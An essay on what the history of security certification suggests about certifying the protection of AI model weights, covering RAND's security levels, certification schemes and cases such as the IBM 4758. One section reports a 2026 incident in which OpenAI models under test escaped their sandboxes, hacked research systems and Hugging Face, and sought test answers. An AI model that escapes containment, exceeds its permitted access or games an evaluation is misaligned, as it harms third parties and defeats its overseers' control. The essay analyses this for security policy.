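# What the history of security certification predicts about certifying the protection of AI model weights

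## What a security certificate is, and what protecting model weights involves

A security certificate is a formal statement by a third party that a product, system or organisation met specified security requirements. It states what it covers and usually how long it is valid. Governments and industries have built certification schemes since the 1980s, first for the operating systems of military computers and later for encryption chips, card payments, cloud services and defence contractors. Model weights, a newer thing to protect, are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers keep them in files, which a thief can copy like any other file. AI companies promise to guard these files, and governments and customers increasingly want outside proof that they do. Whether a certificate could provide that proof depends on what certificates have established in other fields.

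### Why weights are worth stealing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. Its argument starts from the fact that training a leading model costs far more than running one. Training takes a great deal of computing power, data and research, and RAND cited a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the same 2024 estimates, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fill, but many more employees have to know the architecture,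 and an expert might infer it from the weights.

The thief also escapes supervision. A developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers send it requests through an interface, so the developer can log the requests and cut off an account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without being logged or cut off, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

The owner of stolen weights cannot revoke them the way a bank cancels a stolen card number or an administrator revokes a stolen password. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and every copy can be copied again. RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps two, that had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. If a certified card reader turns out to be weak, banks can replace it and absorb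 the fraud losses, but a certifier's mistake about the protection of weights may be impossible to correct after a single theft.

The defender has some advantages too. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot, and most people who use the model don't need to read the file itself. The weights are also a discrete object, so a company can keep them in a few places and restrict access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with the research know-how behind a model, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation.

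### RAND's attackers and levels

A company protecting model weights has to defend against many kinds of attack. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included most of them because it found evidence that someone had used them against real systems, and a few on expert testimony alone. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected machine. But seven involve physical access, from planting a portable device to armed break-in and military takeover, and five work through people, by bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. Defending against one route does not protect against another, so a company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen through one carelessly stored copy.

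Model distillation differs from the rest of the list because the attacker never touches the weight file. Instead, they train their own model on the target model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An inspection that covers only the servers storing the weights would miss distillation.

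RAND then sorted attackers into five grades by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation, and defined a matching security level for each grade, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Resources for one operation | Example of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | Professional opportunism | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
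| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | A world-renowned criminal hacking group |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading state, on one of its few highest-priority targets |

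SL3 also covers disgruntled employees, who have little money or hacking skill but already have inside access. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap.

To work out what each level requires, the experts scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each grade of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND placed each defensive measure in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack that the measure counters, then adjusted the lists over further rounds of comment. The experts rated eight of the 38 attacks as probably infeasible for the three lower grades of attacker but feasible for states. A company can therefore defend itself sensibly against criminals without considering those eight.

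Each level adds requirements to those of the level below. At SL2 a company keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and has outsiders review its security. At SL3 it runs a programme against insider threats and gives staff access to the weights only through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for production use. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND took some of these requirements from existing schemes. The SL3 list includes NIST SP 800-171, the US government's security rules for contractors, and the SL4 list includes FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for federal cloud services.

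Each security level has both a definition and a benchmark. SL3 is defined by an outcome, a system that "can likely thwart" a criminal syndicate or an insider. Its benchmark lists the measures that experts thought were the minimum for that outcome. An auditor can check whether each measure is in place, but nobody can observe the outcome directly without mounting an attack, and even a failed attack is only limited evidence of security. RAND cautioned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

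The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Anyone writing a standard for SL5 has to take a side in that dispute. In 2024 RAND judged that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not feasible, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt at a standard for that level.

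People still use the levels as grades. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Yet in its own August risk report, Anthropic had placed sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards. It may therefore dispute how the assessment was done more than the result. But if Anthropic is right about access, its public grade is not based on an inspection of its internal systems. The remedies under discussion, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting staff access, could also slow model development,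 as Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

### From a standard to a certificate

Certification replaces that sort of argument with a procedure. Such procedures are known as conformity assessment, and they range from a company's own declaration to a government laboratory's tests. In self-attestation, the cheapest form, the company reads the requirements, decides that it meets them and announces that it does. Certification adds outsiders and follows much the same steps in most schemes. Smartcards, which their makers often submit to the international Common Criteria scheme, are a convenient example.

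Certification starts with someone writing down the requirements. In Common Criteria, the requirements document for a type of product is called a protection profile. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, describe it as a specification of the threats to assume and the protection to provide against them. People writing a profile for a smartcard may care less about keeping data secret than about making the card hard to tamper with or copy. No one later in the process has a duty to look for threats that the profile leaves out.

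The applicant then chooses what the certificate will cover, which Common Criteria calls the target of evaluation. This might be the chip alone or the chip with its operating system, in a particular version and with particular settings. For a developer's weights, the certificate could cover anything from one server room to every place where a copy exists, including a cloud provider's data centre.

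An evaluator then examines what is inside the boundary. Depending on the scheme, this means reading design documents, interviewing staff, running tests or trying to break in. The evaluator is usually a commercial laboratory or audit firm, and it must be accredited, meaning officially recognized as competent, before its findings count. A certification body uses the evaluator's report to decide whether to issue the certificate. In Common Criteria this body is a national authority, but for ISO 27001, a standard for managing security, the audit firm normally issues the certificate too.

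The decision by a separate body matters because, without it, the certifier may take no responsibility for a product's flaws. British banks once described the PIN pads in shops as "Common Criteria Evaluated". A laboratory had evaluated them against a profile that the banking industry had written, but the vendors had never sought certification, and the banks' trade association kept both the results and the laboratory's name confidential. Anderson and Fuloria recount that when researchers found the devices easy to tamper with, GCHQ, the agency that regulated such laboratories in Britain, disclaimed responsibility because it had not certified them.

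Certificates have to be maintained after they are issued. An ISO 27001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. A product certificate applies only to the version the laboratory evaluated, so a maker who changes the product must either have it evaluated again or sell something slightly different from what was tested. A certificate ends when it expires or when the certification body withdraws it because the holder no longer meets the requirements. The authorities can also withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

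A security evaluation has limits even when it is carried out perfectly. Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, a short history by the security specialist Rick Smith, describes evaluations and certificates as due diligence that does not guarantee a device or system is safe.

### Why anyone pays for one

The economic case for certification comes from the economist George Akerlof's used-car example, which Anderson and Fuloria retell. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" that keep breaking down and are worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers do not. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, so buyers will offer no more than that. At that price, the owners of good cars keep them unless they have to sell. The share of lemons rises, buyers lower their offers further, and the price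 falls towards $1,000, by which point almost every car on the market is a lemon.

If a fraction *q* of the cars on sale is good, a car is worth on average 1,000 + 1,000*q* dollars to a buyer who cannot tell them apart. This equals $2,000, the value of a good car, only when *q* is 1. If there are any lemons at all, owners of good cars are offered less than their cars are worth, which is enough to start the slide. Economists call the cause asymmetric information, which means that one side of the bargain knows something the other cannot check.

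If every owner now applies to an inspector who passes all 50 good cars and one lemon in ten, 55 cars are certified, with an average value of about $1,909. If the inspector passes every car, the average drops back to $1,500 and the owners have paid the fee for nothing. The certificate's value comes entirely from the lemons that fail. A lemon owner who gets a car past the stricter inspector and sells it at the average certified value gains $909, so lemon owners have a good reason to look for a lenient inspector. Anderson and Fuloria state the general condition that a certificate works as a signal only if a good seller can obtain it more cheaply than a bad one.

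AI developers resemble the car sellers in that they know far more about their own security than any customer does. But a developer with poor security could keep a good reputation for much longer than someone who sells bad cars. A driver discovers a lemon within months and tells other people, whereas RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone finds them. Many of its government experts also said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

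The people who would suffer from a stolen model are also mostly not its customers. Anderson and Fuloria argue that if Alice guards a system and Bob bears the loss when it fails, Alice will not work hard enough. For this part of the problem, steam boilers are a closer parallel than used cars. Boilers exploded increasingly often from about 1800, and insurers were among those who devised certification for them. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which began by testing fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Insurers had to pay for the damage, so they had good reason to want an inspector who failed bad equipment. It is hard to name anyone in a similar position for model weights.

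### What the existing schemes vouch for

The schemes that make up the record go through roughly the sequence above and end in quite different statements.

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify products. FIPS 140 is the US government standard for hardware and software that encrypts data and holds keys. It has four levels, and the highest amounts to a claim that no known technique will extract the keys. A product certificate covers only the product, and the buyer is responsible for how it is installed and used.

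ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages security. The auditor checks that the company identifies its security risks, picks measures to deal with them, makes someone responsible and corrects what goes wrong. Two certified companies can have very different defences, because each chooses them based on its own risk assessment. A SOC 2 report comes from the accounting profession and is not, strictly speaking, a certificate. It gives an accounting firm's opinion on the controls a company says it has. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls at a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Customers read the report, including any exceptions the firm found, and draw their own conclusions.

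PCI DSS is a set of industry rules that the card companies impose by contract on everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. The largest merchants generally bring in an approved assessor, while small ones mostly assess themselves by questionnaire.

The US government uses FedRAMP and CMMC to check the security of companies it buys from. Under FedRAMP, an assessor examines a cloud service, and a federal official then decides whether the government, which will rely on the service, can accept the remaining risk. This decision is called an authorisation. The Department of Defense uses CMMC to check that its contractors have put in place the required protections for sensitive information. Contractors assess themselves at the lowest level, and government assessors examine them at the highest.

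| Scheme | What the check covers | Who pays for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product, against stated threats and requirements | The vendor |
| FIPS 140 | An encryption module, against four graded levels | The vendor |
| ISO 27001 | How an organisation manages security | The organisation |
| SOC 2 | Controls that a company describes, at a date or over a period | The company |
| PCI DSS | Listed protections for card data | The merchant or service provider |
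| FedRAMP | A cloud service for federal use | The cloud provider; agencies bear the cost of their own review |
| CMMC | Listed protections at a defence contractor | The contractor; the government supplies the assessors at the top level |

Most of these designs descend from, or react to, a line of military work. In 1970 a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, reported on how to protect classified files on computers that many people shared, and already distinguished several kinds of certification. A later report by James Anderson recommended shrinking the security-critical part of an operating system until analysts could examine it completely. This work led to the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book, which ranked systems from C1 up to A1. Engineers at a division of the National Security Agency evaluated the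 systems and completed the first evaluation in 1984. Each evaluation often took two or three years, so certified systems lagged well behind what was on sale, as Anderson and Fuloria describe. Under ITSEC, the European response, government laboratories evaluated products only at the highest levels, and commercial laboratories, paid by the vendor and regulated by the state, evaluated the rest. Common Criteria kept that arrangement in the late 1990s and included protection profiles, which extended evaluation from military secrecy to whatever threats a profile's author specified. The number of evaluations then rose steeply.

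A certifier of weight protection could follow any of these models. It could certify a particular device that holds weights, as in product certification, or the way a developer runs its security department, as in ISO 27001. An accounting firm could report that named controls worked from January to June, and an assessor following the CMMC model could confirm that every measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark was in place. The definition of SL3 requires more than any of these would show. Ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million would probably have to fail to get the weights by any route open to them, and so would a resentful senior researcher. Common Criteria comes closest at its stricter levels, where laboratories test a product against attackers of a stated strength, but testing a product doesn't show whether a developer's staff could be bribed.

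## How much of a system the certificate covers

Two products can hold the same certificate even though the laboratory examined nearly all of one and a small part of the other. The applicant usually proposes the scope of the examination and has good reasons to keep it narrow.

One reason is the amount of work involved. In the late 1990s IBM engineers sought Level 4, the top rating under FIPS 140-1, the version of the standard then in force. They wanted it for the IBM 4758, an encryption card used by banks, and asked the laboratory to examine only the hardware and the small program that starts it. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) reports that the paperwork still approached 1,000 pages, and that the formal analysis of the software alone was longer and more complex than two doctoral theses. Each additional program included in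 the evaluation would have needed the same documentation and analysis.

The grading rule gives vendors a second reason, besides saving money, to leave software out of a module. A module's FIPS rating is the lowest it earns on any of the criteria. If a vendor includes software that merits only Level 2 in a module that otherwise merits Level 4, the whole module drops to Level 2.

Buyers could encourage vendors to certify more of a system by paying more for certificates that cover more, but buyers who look only at the rating will not, which is the used-car problem again. Ideally vendors would certify the parts where assurance matters most, but Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, observe that "economic pressures lead to certification of what is most expedient".

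According to Anderson and Fuloria, many software vendors obtained evaluations that held only for unrealistically stripped-down configurations. Their example is Microsoft's Windows NT, which evaluators examined as a workstation without a disk. Such a machine is of little use except as a thin client, a terminal that relies on a server for storage and most processing. The evaluation did not apply to the ordinary PCs with disks on which offices ran Windows NT.

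### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 cost about $4,000 and sat inside a PC. Banks used it to hold encryption keys, including the keys from which they calculated customers' PINs. In November 1998 it became the first device to reach Level 4. Its makers had set it in resin with four overlapping zigzag conductors, so that anyone drilling in would probably break one and make the card erase its keys. It also erased them if it became too cold or detected X-rays, since either could help an attacker read the memory. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of web pages by two researchers who got the keys out, states that nobody knew of a physical attack on the card.

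They got the keys out through the software. IBM had designed the 4758 as a general platform. Its bottom layer was the hardware and a program called Miniboot, which started the card and controlled what else could run on it. An operating system ran above that, and an application ran on top. The card's public security policy (IBM, 1998) defined the certified module as the hardware plus Miniboot. Most banks ran an application called the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which IBM supplied free with the card. The CCA decided which keys could leave the card and in what form. According to the University of Cambridge pages, the operating system had a Level 3 validation, but nobody had validated the CCA.

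The CCA was supposed to ensure that no single employee could get the most sensitive keys. Mike Bond described its weaknesses in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, and he and Richard Clayton then built a working attack. The CCA still accepted an older, shorter type of key, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility. It also failed to check that the two halves of a longer key belonged together. An insider could therefore use pieces whose values they knew to assemble a key that looked strong, then have the card export its other keys encrypted with that key. According to the University of Cambridge pages, the attack required one insider with the right permission, about 20 minutes with the card, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing.

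IBM replied that the attack assumed a trusted insider who could run programs and copy data freely, and that banks following normal industry practice would prevent this. It added that the card's FIPS certification "remains unaffected". The University of Cambridge researchers agreed that the certification was unaffected, because they had not attacked the certified part. They complained that IBM's marketing of the hardware's rating hid the CCA's lack of one, so only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand what they had bought. Anderson and Fuloria report that most of IBM's customers had not known the CCA was unrated.

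The researchers had told IBM about this type of attack almost a year before they went public. IBM released a corrected CCA in February 2002, and Arnold (2002), an IBM employee, noted on the Bugtraq mailing list that nobody had reported a real attack by this method. The case is evidence of how little the rating covered, although there is no sign that any bank lost money.

IBM had reasons for drawing the boundary where it did. A company that sells a programmable card cannot know what its customers will load onto it, and other developers could have their own software certified on top of the 4758 without repeating the hardware tests. In a later policy document, IBM claims that the platform is secure "no matter what is loaded into Layer 2 and Layer 3", meaning the operating system and the application. In the same passage, IBM acknowledges that an application might reveal its own key. This fairly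 describes what the hardware could guarantee, but banks were buying protection for their keys, and IBM itself supplied the application that revealed them. IBM again left out the upper layers when it certified a successor, the 4764.

### Certifying a design and certifying an installation

The Ware Report of 1970 had anticipated much of this. As Murdoch and colleagues recount, it proposed three kinds of certification.

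Design certification establishes that the safeguards built into a system work as intended and are adequate together. Once a design has passed, each unit built from it needs only a check that its safeguards are present and working.

Installation certification takes place where the system runs. Inspectors confirm that the safeguards are in place and switched on, including on the communication links. They also examine the operating procedures, the physical protection and the administrative structure of the organisation in charge.

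Recertification repeats some of this work periodically. How often it has to happen depends on how long a certificate stays accurate.

Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and Common Criteria all certify designs and leave the installation to the buyer. IBM relied on that division when it defended the 4758 by claiming that a well-run bank would stop the insider. That was a claim about installations, which the FIPS certificate did not cover. Card companies such as Visa and MasterCard ran schemes that included some installation tests, but they kept the procedures and results private.

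The report also warned about joining certified parts to uncertified ones, and expressed doubt that tests could establish whether the boundary between them would hold. It advised more caution the more sensitive the information, before "permitting an uncertified portion to operate in the overall system". Four decades later Murdoch and colleagues found there was still no general technique for reasoning about systems whose components deserve different degrees of trust. An evaluator who has thoroughly tested a part therefore cannot calculate how safe it will be once someone connects it to something else.

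Protecting weights mainly requires installation certification. A chip maker can have a processor's design certified, but RAND's security levels also depend on who holds credentials, where the copies are and whether staff notice when a colleague starts behaving oddly. Inspectors can check those things only at the developer.

### What AI companies' certificates cover now

ISO 27001 and SOC 2 come closer to installation certification, since the auditor looks at a working organisation. But here too the company says which services or departments are in scope.

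OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (28 July 2026) is unusually clear about what is covered. It lists eight enterprise products, from ChatGPT Business to the coding tool Codex, and marks which of them fall under SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a related privacy standard. It lists two government versions separately. The list does not include the consumer version of ChatGPT or any training cluster or research network. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes the ISO 27001 certificate as covering the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. It lists PCI DSS compliance only for the components of ChatGPT that support delegated payments.

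Anthropic likewise presents its ISO 27001 and SOC 2 credentials as applying to its commercial products. *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a document hosted by the software reseller Carahsoft, says those products run in a "production environment" assessed under SOC 2.

These scopes suit the customers who asked for them. A hospital that sends patient records to a chatbot wants to know what happens to those records, and has little reason to care about a research cluster that never receives them. But the research cluster matters a great deal for protecting weights, because models exist there before any customer can use them, and some never leave. The audits may cover more than the listed products. If a company uses one login system for all its staff, for example, auditors will have examined that system when they audited its products. Outsiders cannot tell from a list of products whether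 a company shares systems in this way.

### Five routes, four of them covered

A small calculation illustrates how much an uncovered part can matter. Suppose a thief has five routes to a developer's weights, each with a 20% chance of success. If the thief tries all five and the results are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of at least one success is 67%.

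Now suppose the developer earns a certificate covering four of the routes, and the work cuts the chance of success on each of those to 2%. The thief who tries every route then succeeds with probability 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.8), or 26%, which is a large improvement. But a thief who can work out which route is weakest, and uses only that one, has the same 20% chance as before.

The developer might instead have spent the same money on a less demanding check of all five routes. If that cut each one to 10%, the results would look like this:

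| What the certificate achieves | Thief tries all five routes | Thief takes the weakest route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 20% on every route | 67% | 20% |
| Strict check of four routes: 2% on each, 20% on the fifth | 26% | 20% |
| Moderate check of all five: 10% on each | 41% | 10% |
| Strict check of all five: 2% on each | 10% | 2% |

The narrow, strict certificate works better against an indiscriminate thief, while the wide, moderate one works better against a thief who chooses a route. The wide check would have to bring every route down to about 6% to match the narrow certificate against both.

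The figures are invented, but it is fairly clear which column applies to which attacker. Criminals who try the same few tools on many companies resemble the first thief. An intelligence agency, RAND's example of an SL4 attacker, can study a target before attacking and so resembles the second. The higher the security level a certificate is meant to support, the more its value depends on the weakest route it doesn't cover.

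The assumption of independence also makes the narrow certificate look stronger than it is. Someone who gets into an uncovered research network may be able to approach the covered servers from the inside, where the servers are set up to trust traffic, and the 2% figures might then no longer hold. But a failed attempt may also alert the defenders and ruin the thief's remaining chances, which gives a careful thief another reason to choose one route and avoid the rest.

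### What a boundary for weights would have to contain

A certificate that left no obvious fifth route would need to cover at least the following:

- The training clusters, where the weights come into existence and the developer saves copies as training proceeds, and the inference clusters, which run the finished model for users.
- Researchers' machines. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to scale this back. A laptop with no weights on it can still hold the credentials that reach them.
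- Cloud hosts. If a developer rents its data centres, the host's administrators and guards are part of the protection. The host may have certificates of its own, but then someone has to check the join, where each company may have assumed that the other was responsible for a setting.
- Suppliers of chips, networking equipment and software. Thiergart argued that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so developers would need other controls to make up for components they could not fully trust.
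- Outside testers and investigators, to the extent that a developer gives them more access than a customer has. Their accounts, computers and staff then become possible routes too.
- AI agents that work inside the network. These are models that write and run code, often with credentials and for hours at a time. Thiergart proposed treating them as a new type of insider threat.

No established scheme was written with AI agents in mind, and a 2026 incident is the best evidence that a certificate should cover them. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road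 ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to one highly capable, unreleased research model.

The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agents were searching for answers to their test, not weights, but they also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, access that a weight thief would want. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later called the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind it had found from its models.

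The failure was much like the 4758's. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the models got out through a software package service made by another company, which they could reach from inside the sandbox and which had flaws nobody knew about. A certificate for the sandbox alone could have been accurate the day before the breach.

The configuration mattered too, because OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards of its public products to these internal tests. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that using the production version of ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. An evaluator who had examined only the product would have greatly underestimated the danger of what was running in the research network. The Windows NT evaluation had a similar gap, since it covered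 a less capable version than the one people used.

The first unauthorised message between agents appeared on 12 May, during a training run. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June, so the early activity falls inside the audited period. But it took place in research infrastructure, which the product list does not mention. OpenAI says that the July events did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The auditor's report and the incident report can therefore both be correct.

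OpenAI also had an organisational failure of the kind Ware's installation inspectors would have looked for. One internal team noticed some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that activity meant, and the tests resumed. Since then OpenAI has isolated its sandboxes more strictly and tightened access to model weights. It also paused some workloads that could run code or reach the internet, as Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

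### When a narrow boundary is enough

A certifier might reasonably object that nobody can test everything on that list well, and the 4758 supports the objection. Because its boundary was small, the laboratory could try any physical attack it could think of, and IBM's engineers could have a computer check their proof that the control software preserved its security rules. Nobody could do that for an entire bank, or for an AI company whose researchers change its systems every day. The military researchers of the 1970s made the same argument when they wanted a security component small enough to test completely. Thiergart similarly concludes that the most secure systems at AI developers will have to be radically simpler, because complexity gives attackers more openings.

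The argument holds if the valuable thing can leave only through the certified part, and if that part enforces its limit no matter what the rest of the system does. The 4758 failed the second condition. Its hardware stopped people from cutting their way to the keys, but it released the keys on command from the CCA.

For weights, a device that limits how much data can leave a cluster might meet both conditions. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the device lets out one gigabyte a day. Copying all of them out would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, even if an intruder controlled every computer and AI agent in the cluster. A laboratory could examine such a device as thoroughly as the 4758's hardware, without having to trust the software in the cluster.

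Someone would still have to visit the developer to confirm that the limit is set to one gigabyte, that no other cable leaves the building and that nobody keeps a second copy elsewhere. These checks are broad but fairly shallow, and they make the narrow test of the device worth having. They would not help against distillation, which doesn't involve the weights file.

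## What the evaluator tests, and whether the test measures resistance to attack

Suppose an AI developer's certificate covers a rule that two people must approve every copy of its model weights. An evaluator could read the written policy and confirm that a manager signed it. They could also pick 25 entries from the log of copies made between January and June and check each for two approvals. Or they could give a skilled attacker an ordinary employee's account and see whether the attacker can get a copy out with fewer than two approvals.

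Reading the policy shows that a document exists. Sampling the log shows that the control operated for the copies that went through it, but someone who copied the weights by another route would leave no entry. Only the attack directly tests whether someone could steal the weights. It is also the most expensive check, and its result depends on the attacker's skill.

*System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, holds that what counts is whether "capable motivated people have beat up on the system enough". It also describes a shift from testing products towards assessing how their developers work. This makes some sense, because some programmers write code with a tenth as many bugs as others, and some organisations do consistently better than the rest. But assessing developers gives only indirect evidence of whether a product resists attack.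 ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, requires a company to document how it designs, tests and audits its work. Some companies use it to trace faults to their source and stop them recurring, but Anderson thinks it is very often a box-ticking exercise.

### Where the schemes stand

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm mainly checks whether a company's controls operate. It does not try to break in. The company may include among its controls an annual penetration test, in which a hired team attacks its systems. The auditor then confirms that the test took place and that someone dealt with the findings, so a company whose testers got in every year could still receive a clean report on that control.

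FIPS 140 laboratories work through a fixed list of test requirements, which include physical attack at the higher levels. Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At each step up, the developer supplies more evidence about the design, and at three of the six steps the laboratory must also assume a stronger attacker.

| Scheme and level | Evidence about design and operation | Attacks the evaluator tries |
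|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of the controls at one date | None |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation over some months | None |
| FIPS 140 Level 1 | Documents; correct working of the encryption | No physical attack |
| FIPS 140 Level 2 | The same, with more on who may use the module | Opening the module, to see whether this leaves visible traces |
| FIPS 140 Level 3 | The same, with stricter identification of users | Opening covers, to see whether the module erases its keys |
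| FIPS 140 Level 4 | The same, with the most detailed design evidence | Penetrating the casing from any side; extreme temperature and voltage |
| Common Criteria EAL1 to EAL3 | Specifications and, from EAL2, design documents | Those open to an attacker of basic potential |
| EAL4 | Fuller design documents and source code | Enhanced-basic potential |
| EAL5 | A partly formalised design | Moderate potential |
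| EAL6 and EAL7 | A more formal design, with mathematical proof at EAL7 | High potential |

The Common Criteria label can mislead because attack testing is a separate component, graded from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and a vendor can raise that grade without raising anything else, as smartcard makers often do. A smartcard marked EAL4+ may have gone through the strictest attack testing in the scheme, while the maker of an operating system with the same mark may have added only a procedure for fixing flaws. Anderson and Fuloria complain that the scheme lets whoever writes a protection profile emphasise process, whereas the higher levels of the Orange Book involved rigorous penetration testing.

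A buyer therefore has to check the attack component as well as the level. In a certificate of weight protection, the equivalent would be a separate line stating who carried out the test attacks on the developer, for how long and with what access.

### Locks that resisted picking

Testing by attack has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the attacks. UL 437, an Underwriters' Laboratories standard for high-security locks, requires a lock to resist picking for a set time. A burglar can also open many locks by bumping, which involves inserting a cut-down key, applying a slight turning force and tapping the key with a soft hammer. The tap bounces the pins up to the line where the cylinder can turn.

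Anderson and Fuloria report that most high-security locks on the market proved easy to open covertly with bumping and similar techniques. Neither of the American standards for such locks, UL 437 and BHMA 156.30, covered bumping, vibration or ways of bypassing the mechanism. A laboratory could therefore test a lock competently and pass it honestly even though the lock was easy to bump open. Anderson and Fuloria argue that the vendors had in effect written the standards and had picked threats they could handle fairly easily. Underwriters' Laboratories later set up a task force to rewrite its standards for locks, safes, vaults and cash machines.

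A longer list of attacks would have fixed the lock standard, but it would have done less for the national medical database that Iceland set up in the late 1990s, another of Anderson and Fuloria's cases. The database's security documents specified passwords and audit logs but avoided discussing inference in detail. In inference, a user combines permitted queries to learn facts about one patient. An evaluator could have confirmed that every password worked without examining this risk. Distillation poses a similar difficulty for AI developers because it leaves the weight file untouched. If the requirements cover only theft of the file, testing against them will not reveal that distillation was left out.

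### Putting a score on an attack

The smartcard industry keeps its list of attacks open to additions and rates how difficult each attack is. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the method in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which contains a catalogue of attacks compiled by chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies. A laboratory must consider every attack in the catalogue, though it need not carry all of them out, and ENISA encourages it to look for new ones. A laboratory that discovered the smartcard equivalent of lock bumping could use it in an evaluation at once. Vendors help compile this catalogue too, but they share the work with people whose job is to break their products.

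The evaluator assigns points for the effort an attack takes in each of two phases. The first, identification, is devising the attack and showing that it works. The second, exploitation, is repeating it on another card, under the pessimistic assumption that the first attacker has passed on full instructions. The attack potential is the sum of the points from both phases.

In one of ENISA's worked examples, a flaw in a bare chip lets an attacker get past an authentication check by firing a laser at the chip at the right moment.

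| Factor | Possible points: identification | Possible points: exploitation | Laser attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 6 (over four months) | 0 to 10 | Under a month to devise, under a week to repeat | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 7 (experts in several fields) | 0 to 6 | Someone proficient, short of an expert | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few individuals) | 0 to 5 | Public information | 0 + 0 |
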